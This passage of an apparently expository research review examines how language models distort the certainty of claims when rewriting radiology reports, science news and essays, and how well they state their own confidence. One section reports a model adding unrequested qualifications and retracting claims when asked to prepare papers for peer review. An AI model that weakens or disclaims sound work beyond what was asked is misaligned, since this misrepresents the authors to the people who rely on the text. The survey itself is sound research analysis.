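However, about 35 percent of the pairs are plain negations such as "no pneumonia". A model that dropped the "no" would be reporting a disease the patient doesn't have, which these models seem unlikely to do often. Suppose 35 percent of the claims in Gemini's summaries were negations. If Gemini preserved all of them, every lost cue was a lost hedge, and 59 percent of the hedged claims became flat assertions. If Gemini instead reworded every negation in a way the software didn't recognise, only about 5 percent of the hedged claims became flat assertions. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published figures don't show where the true rate falls between them.

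Some of the flat assertions may also be correct. A note about a hospital stay often records a suspicion and then its confirmation, such as concern about a blood clot on Monday and a scan showing one on Tuesday. The benchmark lists each diagnosis once per document and has no category for confirmed ones, so it could record the suspicion and miss the confirmation. A summary that says the patient had a clot would then be correct, but the software would count it as having dropped a hedge.

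### When leaving a claim out changes the certainty

The software could not find between 45 and 67 percent of the source claims in the rewrites. Many of these omissions are probably harmless. A brief summary doesn't need to list every disease the patient doesn't have, and a patient may be better off without a list of normal organs.

Other omissions do change how sure the text sounds. Suppose a radiologist writes "probable pneumonia, but a tumour cannot be excluded", and the summary says only "probable pneumonia". By the benchmark's rates, the model has preserved one claim perfectly and dropped another. The next doctor to read the summary has no reason to order a scan after the antibiotics to check that the shadow has gone. The doctor may also become surer of the pneumonia because the summary leaves out the other possible diagnosis.

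Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader would have believed without the claim. If the patient is young and has a fever, the doctor would hardly have considered a tumour, so the omitted phrase was the only warning. A doctor who ordered the scan because of a suspected tumour could take the omission to mean that the scan showed no sign of one. Du and colleagues' retention rate gives equal weight to routine negative findings, rival diagnoses and doubts that call for another test. A fairer score would count the three separately.

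### Three percent or forty percent?

Belem and colleagues found far less distortion in whole radiology texts. They had five models paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports, each with at least one uncertain sentence. Certainty changed in only 2.0 to 5.0 percent of the sentences compared, as judged by a model. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It was judged to have changed the certainty of 3.4 percent of sentences here, but in Du and colleagues' study it removed the uncertainty cue from 42 to 45 percent of the claims it retained.

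Most of the gap probably comes from the studies' different denominators. Belem and colleagues calculated their rate over all rewritten sentences that the judge could match to the source, including confident ones such as "The right lung is clear." Du and colleagues used only claims that the source had hedged or negated. Findings sections in this collection average about six sentences. If one of the six is hedged and every change affects a hedged sentence, a rate of 3.4 percent for all sentences corresponds to about 20 percent for hedged ones. If two are hedged, it corresponds to about 10 percent.

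The tasks also differed. A model summarizing a long discharge note for a handoff has to cut text, and hedges are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues instead asked for either a paraphrase with no more sentences than the original or a numbered list with one observation per item, in the original order. Those formats give a model less reason to merge or compress claims.

Du and colleagues also prioritized documents with many different levels of doubt. Some of these documents are likely to describe complicated hospital stays, in which suspicions change from day to day. Belem and colleagues selected for uncertainty too, but they required only one tentative sentence.

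Reworded negations widen the gap between the two results. A judge that reads both sentences should see no difference, while software that searches for listed cues may count the negation as lost. But the judge may overlook real changes in whole texts, as Kaliutau's judges did.

Belem and colleagues had the same five models rewrite 800 single radiology sentences, half of them uncertain. The distortion rate was 24 to 38 percent for paraphrases and 13 to 27 percent for simplified versions. Models made the most tentative sentences sound more certain in about 25 to 30 percent of cases. For chest X-ray reports, then, a plausible estimate is that models strengthen between a tenth and a third of the hedged statements they keep, though the judge would call many of those changes slight.

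The older classifier would give a lower estimate. For Claude Haiku's simplified sentences, it found a distortion rate of 5.1 percent, compared with 20.1 percent from the model judge. Running both studies' methods on the same rewrites would be the most direct way to settle their disagreement.

The two studies also differ on whether patient versions distort uncertainty the most. In Du and colleagues' results, patient versions preserved less doubt than summaries did. In Belem and colleagues' sentence tests, four of the five models distorted certainty less when simplifying than when paraphrasing. This may be because the simplification prompt required the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt required only a one-sentence paraphrase.

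Newer or larger models may not solve the problem. When Belem and colleagues tested larger models from three families on radiology paraphrases, the rate stayed at about 27 percent for Claude and fell from 24 to 19 percent for Gemini. Among the GPT models, the middle size did best, at 11 percent.

Hospital text may also pass through a model more than once, for example when one tool tidies a report and another summarises it. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models paraphrase their own output five times. Claude Haiku had strengthened 20 percent of the radiology sentences after the first paraphrase and 40 percent after the fifth. In one case, small amounts of fluid that "could be" present became fluid that "may be present", and then fluid that was present, although each change looks minor when compared only with the previous version.

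### Planting a change and looking for it

Another way to test rewriting is to change the source and check whether the rewrite changes with it. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, built a dictionary of 247 terms, each with replacements that would change a report's meaning. They used it to alter the impressions of CT and MRI reports, sometimes by swapping one certainty phrase for another. Six models then wrote patient summaries of the original and altered impressions of 300 reports, and GPT-5 judged the results.

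The best summariser, GPT-5-mini, preserved certainty in about 85 percent of its summaries after term swaps and about 90 percent after the researchers deleted part of the impression. These are rates per summary, so they look worse than rates per claim would. The impressions averaged about three numbered points each. If errors occur independently in each point, an error rate of 15 percent per summary corresponds to roughly 5 percent per point, close to Belem and colleagues' figure for whole reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved the facts, including their certainty, in 70 to 76 percent of summaries after term swaps, and two small open-weight models did so in fewer than half.

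The planted changes were harder to carry over. When the researchers swapped a certainty phrase, the change went undetected in 22.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's summaries. Some of these misses may come from the scoring method. The judge listed the differences between the two summaries, and software then searched that list for the swapped terms, so it could have missed a change that the judge described in other words. The published rate also doesn't show whether the summaries tended to sound too sure or not sure enough.

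Two trainee radiologists scored 105 of the summaries by the same rules. GPT-5, the judge, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was only moderate in both cases (0.55 to 0.56 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). Paschali and colleagues also sorted the invented content in a subset of the summaries and found that some of it consisted of added confidence qualifiers. Models can therefore insert expressions of certainty that the radiologist never wrote, as well as delete ones that the radiologist did write.

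### Impressions written by a model

*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues, July 2026) compared 100 impressions by GPT-4o with 100 by trainees at a hospital in Ottawa. The reports described PET/CT scans, which doctors use mainly in cancer care to see the body's structure and how active its tissues are. The model received the patient's history, the technical details and the trainee's written findings. Three specialists scored the impressions without knowing who had written them.

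GPT-4o used at least one certainty phrase in 94 percent of its impressions, compared with 81 percent for the trainees. Its phrases also averaged 4.23 out of 5 for strength, against 3.69 for the trainees. Khatami and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tended to express more confidence, and they count improved decisiveness among the model's benefits.

The strength scores do not support this. An impression without a certainty phrase scored 0, and the trainees wrote more of those. Without them, the averages are about equal, at 4.50 for the model (4.23 ÷ 0.94) and 4.56 for the trainees (3.69 ÷ 0.81). Scoring these impressions as 0 is also odd, because "liver metastases" sounds surer than "probable liver metastases".

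The model's more frequent use of certainty phrases is also unsurprising, because its prompt included a lexicon with the same five levels of probability as the New York one and an instruction to use its phrases. The trainees wrote their impressions during routine work. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o can follow a lexicon, but not how it would express uncertainty without one. The two sets of impressions also covered different patients, and the trainees had access to pathology reports and earlier scans that the model was not given.

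The specialists criticised seven of the model's impressions and four of the trainees' under the heading "uncertainty/lack of qualifiers". Khatami and colleagues take this to mean that the model was more tentative, which seems to contradict their claim that it was more confident. The heading could also mean that hedges were missing. With 100 impressions in each group, a difference of seven to four could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports it as significant.

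The specialists rated 92 percent of the model's impressions and 91 percent of the trainees' as correct. They judged correctness against the written findings, without seeing images or later test results. An impression could therefore count as correct even if the findings were wrong or the patient turned out not to have the disease.

*The rules of actionable reporting* advises radiologists to avoid hedging when they are strongly certain, so decisive wording is good only when the evidence is strong. To find out whether the model's confidence was justified, researchers would need to follow the patients. If "consistent with" means over 90 percent certainty, biopsies or later scans should confirm more than nine in ten of the diagnoses it introduces. The model and the trainees should write impressions for the same patients, with the same information and the same lexicon. A quicker check would be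 to compare each impression with the findings behind it. If the findings call a metastasis "possible" and the model changes this to "consistent with", it has added confidence without seeing the scan.

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study at a Florida cancer centre. Ten clinicians rated three impressions for each of 200 CT reports, but they did not score certainty. The original radiologist wrote one impression, a model trained on the hospital's own reports wrote another, and a general-purpose model wrote the third. Several of the researchers work for Rad AI, which sells software for writing impressions.

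Radiologists liked the trained model's impressions about as much as the originals and clearly preferred both to the general-purpose model's, which were roughly twice as long. The cancer doctors had no significant preference. All groups thought the impressions were very unlikely to cause harm. But the raters' agreement about correctness and clinical usefulness was close to chance, so these ratings would be a poor way to detect a change from "possible" to "probable".

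### When clinicians correct a model's draft

Some hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of drafts from two commercial systems with the notes that clinicians at University of California hospitals signed, to see what the clinicians changed.

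When clinicians reworded sentences, they added hedging to unhedged text in 4,803 sections and removed all hedging from the text in 3,135. The most common swap between hedges was from "likely" to "possibly" (71 cases), and the reverse was not among the ten most common. This suggests the drafts sometimes expressed more certainty than the clinicians wanted.

The overall count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clinicians also made the text longer. In the sections with hedges, the average reworded passage grew from 12.8 words to 19.8, while hedges per hundred words fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3. Clinicians may have added hedges simply because they added detail. The word list also includes common words like "if" and "or", which often don't express doubt about a diagnosis.

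Zhou and colleagues compared the draft only with the final note, not with the conversation it was based on. A doctor might say "It's probably a virus" to reassure a patient, then write "possible viral infection" in the note for legal protection. In that case, the model reported the spoken certainty correctly and the doctor changed it afterwards.

### Do the changes affect patients?

Studies of simplified reports mostly measure whether people understand and like them. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled 38 such studies, covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the simplified versions at 4.04. In 13 of the studies, clinicians found errors in 7.2 percent of the simplified reports. The figure for clinically significant errors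 was 0.9 percent, based on only two studies.

Those error rates may not measure the same thing as Du and colleagues' results, which look worse. Alabed and colleagues' main pooled outcomes did not include a separate score for certainty. A clinician asked to rate accuracy might see nothing wrong with "you have pneumonia" when the original said "probable pneumonia", especially if everything else was right. The high ratings for understanding have a similar weakness, because a text without hedges is easier to read and readers can feel they have understood it when they have missed the doubt. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a randomised, blinded study, lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the risks of simplification, but the outcome named in its title is also readers' opinion of the text.

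None of these studies of clinical rewriting measured whether a changed hedge led anyone to order a different test or treatment. The harm estimates in Phadke and colleagues' study are clinicians' judgements of the text, not records of what happened to patients. Du and colleagues plan to study whether distorted text changes clinicians' decisions. For now, the harm has to be inferred from what doctors say they would do at different probabilities and how much the wording shifts their probability estimates.

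## Scientific findings in summaries, news and edited prose

Press officers and journalists were rewriting experts' claims for the public long before language models existed. They start from research papers, which contain hedges, like radiology reports. Studies of their work show how often people change how certain an expert's claim sounds, which provides a standard for judging models.

### Press releases and news stories

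*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than anything in the paper. Of the relevant releases, 40 percent gave more direct health advice than the paper did, and 33 percent made stronger causal claims. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same group, found lower rates in releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, with 23 percent exaggerating advice and 21 percent exaggerating causal claims.

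In the journal study, 80 percent of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 26 percent when it had not. Press offices therefore seem to introduce much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists. But the study was observational, and journalists may have overstated some of the same findings even if the press release had not.

Journalists also pass on caveats from press releases. Only about 15 percent of releases contained a caveat, such as a warning that more research was needed, but the odds that the news included one were more than nine times higher when the release did. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced coverage or that exaggeration increased it. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that exaggeration in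 press releases fell after researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

People may have more reason to drop a hedge on social media. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research and found that users shared the more uncertain ones less often. An experiment with posts written in more and less certain versions gave the same result.

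However, an exaggerated claim can sound less certain than the original. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper that reported a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting. The news version said that talking to children about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders. Sumner and colleagues would count this change from correlation to cause as exaggeration, but the news version sounds less certain than the paper.

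Wührl and colleagues took 800 findings from papers in four sciences, each paired with a sentence from a news story or a tweet reporting it. People with a degree in a related field rated how certain each version sounded on a four-point scale. The ratings differed in 60 percent of pairs. The report sounded more certain than the paper in about 33 percent of pairs, so it must have sounded less certain in about 27 percent.

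Some of those changes are probably noise. The raters agreed only a little better than chance, and they judged each sentence on its own, so two equally certain sentences could easily get different ratings. The researchers combined several people's answers to reduce this noise. The share of pairs with a change is also higher because they left out reports that were almost identical to the paper.

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with sentences from news stories and found that the news was less certain on average. They suggest that journalists may replace exact figures with words like "roughly" to help lay readers. But they scored each sentence separately with a small language model, and Belem and colleagues showed that such scorers barely detect strengthened claims. This could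 make news look less certain than it is.

### Are models worse than journalists?

Belem and colleagues make the most direct comparison between models and journalists. Their model judge flagged changed certainty in 44 to 75 percent of models' news rewrites and in 23.9 percent of human-written news sentences about the same findings. Models seem to change certainty two or three times as often as journalists, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the gap.

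A model received only one sentence and an instruction to write like a *New York Times* journalist, while a journalist could have read the whole paper or phoned its author. The journalist might have dropped a "may" because another passage justified a firmer statement.

The choice of sentences also favours the journalists. Belem and colleagues used only pairs that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 for similarity of content. This may have excluded sentences in which a journalist badly distorted a finding, whereas every model rewrite counted. Belem and colleagues also don't mention removing near-copies, which Wührl and colleagues did remove, and a journalist who copies a sentence from the paper leaves its certainty unchanged.

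Both groups took their pairs from the same collection, but one found changes in 24 percent of the human reports and the other in 60 percent. The choice of method therefore changes the human rate by about as much as the gap between humans and models. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions, then have the same people judge the results.

### Summaries of research papers

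Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at whether models make findings sound broader than they were. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of them summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They called a summary's conclusion broad if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of the people in the study.
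- It reported a result in the present tense. "Caffeine did not increase extra heartbeats" describes one trial, while "caffeine does not increase extra heartbeats" describes caffeine.
- It recommended something. One paper's results supported using the Mediterranean diet, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows the percentages of the models' summaries that had one when the prompt was a simple request to summarise.

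| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Meta | Llama 2 51% | Llama 3.3 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek 46% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, although the newer ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The two Llama models are the best evidence for the trend, because the researchers ran both with the same settings. They used most of the other newer models through a chat website, whose settings they didn't know. All of these models are now old, so the trend may not have continued. Asking for accuracy made most of the models broaden the findings more.

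Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 medical abstracts and narrowed those of only two. A split this uneven would almost never occur if the model were equally likely to do either. The researchers also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, which is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude did better than most of the other models, but it also tended to broaden conclusions.

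Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with short summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for an expert audience. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for the human summaries. The difference is smaller when expressed as a ratio of percentages. If 30 percent of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68 percent of the models' summaries would, a little more than twice as many. The experts are also a demanding standard, since a university press office has more reason to promote its research.

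The combined score largely measures tense, which weakens all these figures. The researchers' definition of a claim about a whole category requires the present tense, and recommendations usually use it too. In their detailed counts for the older models, the number of summaries that became broad always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Some of those switches mislead readers, but others are the normal way to state a conclusion in English. The change from specific patients to a whole category is more worrying, and GPT-4 Turbo made it in about a quarter of its summaries of the 200 abstracts.

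### Broader is not the same as surer

A model can broaden a claim without changing its hedge. "The drug may have helped the patients in this trial" and "the drug may help patients" both contain "may", but the second applies to far more people. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often kept hedges such as "suggests" and "may". A judge that compared only the certainty of the wording could reasonably rate the original and broadened claims as equal.

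Greater generality and greater certainty also seem to occur fairly independently in human writing. In Wührl and colleagues' pairs, 146 reports were both more general and more certain than the paper. Given how common each change was, about 130 to 140 would be expected by chance.

Even so, keeping the hedge can overstate the evidence, because a broad claim is less likely to be true than a narrow one that it includes. Suppose a trial makes it 90 percent likely that a drug works in middle-aged adults, and that if it does, there is a 60 percent chance that it also works in people over 80. The probability that it works in both groups is

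0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

If a summary changes "very likely works in middle-aged adults" to "very likely works in adults of any age", the hedge is the same but now expresses far too much confidence.

Whether this affects a reader depends on how they plan to use the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee describe a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, in which two weekly doses controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary simply described dulaglutide as an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. A doctor planning to use one of those doses for six months would lose little by reading only the summary, but one planning years of treatment could mistake it for evidence about long-term use, which the trial didn't provide. For the second doctor, the broader claim has much the same effect as deleting the word "may".

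Belem and colleagues measured how certainty changed when five models rephrased 500 academic abstracts from 2020 or summarised each in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims that the judge could match, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This skew towards increases was stronger than in their tests on single sentences or medical reports. However, they describe checking only the medical version of the judge, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

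More recent models still overstate research when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with the documents the reports cited. A model judged that the conclusions went beyond those documents in strength or scope, to at least a materially misleading degree, in roughly a quarter of cases for two GPT-5.6 models, half for Claude Opus 5.5 and nine in ten for Gemini Deep Research. These systems drew their own conclusions from many papers, so the failures are not strictly rewriting errors, but some involve leaving out conditions and mixed evidence, as bad summaries do.

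### When editing makes a text more neutral

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a change that seems to go in the opposite direction. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who had the model write much of their text, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher than among people without a model. This increase is relative, so a share of 30 percent, for example, would rise to about 51 percent.

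The random assignment makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because the researchers assigned only access to the model, and participants decided how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money may be more likely both to let a model write the essay and to submit a neutral one.

Neutrality is also different from uncertainty, since a writer can state with complete confidence that money helps some people and not others. If a model turns "money brings happiness" into that balanced view, it has replaced the writer's opinion, which is arguably worse than weakening it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI assistance made writers of political paragraphs seem more confident of their opinions, which shows that neutrality and uncertainty don't always go together.

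Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The revisions tended to be more supportive of the cars, and the meaning often changed even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain. It also reversed the comparison, so the conclusion made less sense because the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits but America was still not ready.

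The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay's claims, evidence and wording, so some of the unwanted changes may have been attempts to follow those comments. The researchers measured the overall shift in meaning with embeddings, which can easily miss a lost hedge. The example shows that a grammar edit can inflate certainty, but the study does not establish how often this happens.

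### When models add doubt

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models don't always inflate certainty. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15 percent of the original claims. GPT-6-astra, a much newer OpenAI model, weakened or narrowed 38 percent and retracted another 7.9 percent, meaning that it explicitly denied them. No other model retracted more than 1 percent.

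How much doubt the same model added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked six of the models only to polish the text, the models added no more unsupported doubts than the authors had, and they softened just 3 to 11 percent of the claims. The models added more doubts when the prompt mentioned reviewers, and also when it asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning review. These experiments were designed to detect added doubt, so they do not rule out that polishing inflated some claims.

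Asking a model to make a paper survive review invites changes to the paper's claims, so a weaker claim is not necessarily a distortion. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. In one of the unnecessary changes, GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores had confirmed that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more. The model had been given only one paragraph, without the evidence elsewhere in the paper.

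The added qualifications were less useful than the corrections to claims. The students checked 60 of these qualifications, from three models, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. The qualifications still made the authors seem less certain. Four other PhD students rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 after reading GPT-6-astra's polished versions and 3.38 after reading versions revised to answer a reviewer's concerns. The drop is large, but four readers are too few to estimate it reliably.

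Authors who use AI reviewers to choose between drafts may get conflicting advice. Liao and colleagues found that two AI reviewers gave revised paragraphs lower scores after a third model removed the qualifications. But in *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of 504 papers, three AI reviewers gave lower scores when researchers added hedges to confident rewrites. One possible explanation is that AI reviewers score papers higher for stating limitations but lower for frequent use of "may" and "perhaps". If so, authors who revise to raise their scores could end up with firmer sentences and more disclaimers in the same paper.

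## Models' own stated confidence and the causes of the shift

Most research on how language models express uncertainty is about their own answers. If a user asks which year a treaty took effect and a model replies "probably 1842", the word "probably" expresses the model's own uncertainty. Its verbal calibration is good if its "probably" answers are right about as often as the word suggests. When a model rewrites a radiology report, the uncertainty is the radiologist's, and the model only has to preserve it. Developers have worked for years on how models express their own uncertainty, but that work may not make models better at preserving an expert's.

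### How well models state their own confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to maths questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked existing models how confident they were, without special training. Wang and colleagues, who also measured radiologists' calibration, ran a similar test on leading models from 2024. The models answered one set of science exam questions and another set that plays on common misconceptions. They gave their confidence either as a probability or as a phrase from a fixed list. The table shows each model's expected calibration error (lower is better).

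| Model | Science, number | Science, phrase | Misconceptions, number | Misconceptions, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Phrases were better calibrated than numbers in all six comparisons. However, GPT-4o wrote the 12 phrases and assigned each a probability. Calibration was worse when the researchers took the phrases and their meanings from a survey of people. Some of the advantage therefore exists only for readers who interpret the phrases as GPT-4o does.

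As with radiologists, phrases can have a low calibration error without being informative. Claude's phrases had the lowest error in the table, 0.06, on the science questions. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), was 0.22. Claude answered 66 percent of those questions correctly. If it had attached "66 percent" to every answer, its Brier score would also have been about 0.22 (0.66 × 0.34), so the phrases gave a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

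Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models mostly lack this second ability, which they call discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by declining to answer when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues would rather have models give the doubtful answers and hedge them.

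Recent results on how well models' hedges match their accuracy are not encouraging. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. It compared each model's stated confidence with two signals that users don't normally see, the probability the model assigned to its chosen option and how often it chose that option in ten attempts. The hidden probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the repeated attempts, then hedge phrases, then stated percentages. The percentages were often multiples of five and were sometimes below 25, although a random guess among four options would be right 25 percent of the time.

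In a smaller test on open questions, phrases did slightly better than the hidden probabilities, but both had calibration errors of around 0.5, which is very poor. The study covered only models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better.

### Matching the model's internal confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a different standard. A model's words should match its own internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. To estimate that confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original one. A model judge then rates how decisive the original answer sounds. For an answer with n claims, where Dᵢ is the decisiveness of a claim and Cᵢ is the model's confidence in it, the faithfulness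 score is

F = 1 − (1 ÷ n) × Σ |Dᵢ − Cᵢ|

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and that he was born in 1961. None of the 20 new answers contradicts the first claim, but eight give a different birth year. The model's confidence is 1 in the first claim and 0.6 in the second. If both claims sound completely certain, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2, or 0.8. Putting "I think" before the birth year would bring the score closer to 1.

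The researchers compare models by averaging the score evenly over all levels of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on plain questions because they never hedged. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70, and most of the others barely changed. The models often hedged answers they were sure of and left doubtful ones unhedged.

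Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found much the same weakness in 16 models. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, by up to 61 percent. But some methods for improving factual calibration made that match worse. The two goals conflict when, for example, a model gives the same wrong birth year every time, because matching its internal confidence means stating the year flatly, while good calibration would require a hedge.

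Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each used hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by always using "perhaps" with high confidence. For each phrase, they calculated a model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it. The averages shifted from one kind of task to another, and different phrases often had similar averages. For most models, the order of the phrases by average confidence seemed stable across tasks, but that was partly because the researchers had counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation between the orders on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

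*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. It also shows that internal confidence is hard to measure. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of the model QwQ-32B was 0.82 when measured from its internal activity, 0.61 from word probabilities, and 0.70 from repeated sampling. The model answered 11 percent of the questions correctly. A finding that a model's words do or don't match its internal confidence therefore depends on the researchers' method of measuring that confidence.

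### Why this skill does not carry over to rewriting

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist writes "possible COPD" to mean about a 50 percent chance. A model with access to the patient's records would diagnose COPD in 19 of 20 attempts. Among similar patients whose reports contain the same phrase, 70 percent have the disease. A writer would need different wording to convey each of these numbers.

| What the wording should match | Probability | Suitable wording |
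|---|---|---|
| The certainty the radiologist expressed | 50% | "possible COPD" |
| The model's internal confidence | 95% | "almost certainly COPD" |
| How often such patients have COPD | 70% | "probable COPD" |

Only the first wording has source fidelity. To produce it, a model has to interpret the radiologist's phrase and carry it over, but it doesn't have to assess the patient. A program that copied the sentence word for word would do this task perfectly without any information about COPD, while a model that always expressed its own confidence accurately would fail at it.

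The standard test of internal confidence can give a bad paraphrase a perfect score because it compares the model's wording only with the model's own confidence, not with the original sentence. If a model paraphrases the radiologist's sentence 21 times and drops the hedge every time, none of the versions contradicts another, so the model's estimated confidence is 1. The wording also sounds completely certain, so the faithfulness score is 1 as well.

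Training a model to express its own uncertainty could make its rewriting worse. If it learned to hedge any claim in which it had low confidence, it might soften a specialist's firm diagnosis of a rare disease. None of the studies above tested the same models on both skills, so this is only a possibility.

Some systems need to preserve the uncertainty in a source text in order to express their own confidence well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to put a numerical confidence score on each sentence of its answer. The training rewards scores that match the model's consistency across repeated answers, and gives an extra reward when the model also predicts how good that match will be. A second model then rewrites the answer and turns the scores into hedges. If the second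 model changed "possible" to "probable" while smoothing the prose, it would undo some of the training.

### May a rewriter correct the expert?

Measured against the 70 percent figure, a reader who takes "possible" to mean 50 percent underestimates the probability of disease by 20 points. If a model changes the word to "probable" and the reader takes that to mean 75 percent, the error shrinks to 5 points, but the rewrite misreports the confidence the radiologist expressed.

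Correcting "possible" to "probable" could benefit patients. Suppose 100 patients have "possible" in their reports and 70 of them have the disease. If treatment does 2 units of good to someone who is ill and 3 units of harm to someone who isn't, doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above 60 percent. Doctors who read "possible" as 50 percent would treat nobody. Doctors who read "probable" as 75 percent would treat everyone, doing 140 units of good and 90 of harm, a net benefit of 50 units. It would be hard to justify leaving the 70 ill patients untreated on the grounds that the rewrite was faithful.

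But those 100 patients may not be alike. Perhaps 60 have radiologists who hedge by habit, and 90 percent of these patients are ill. The other 40 are borderline cases, and 40 percent of them are ill. That makes 54 + 16, or 70 patients with the disease. Changing every "possible" to "probable" cuts the error for the first group from 40 percentage points to 15, but raises it for the second from 10 to 35. The model can't distinguish the groups from the word alone, though the radiologist might have been able to.

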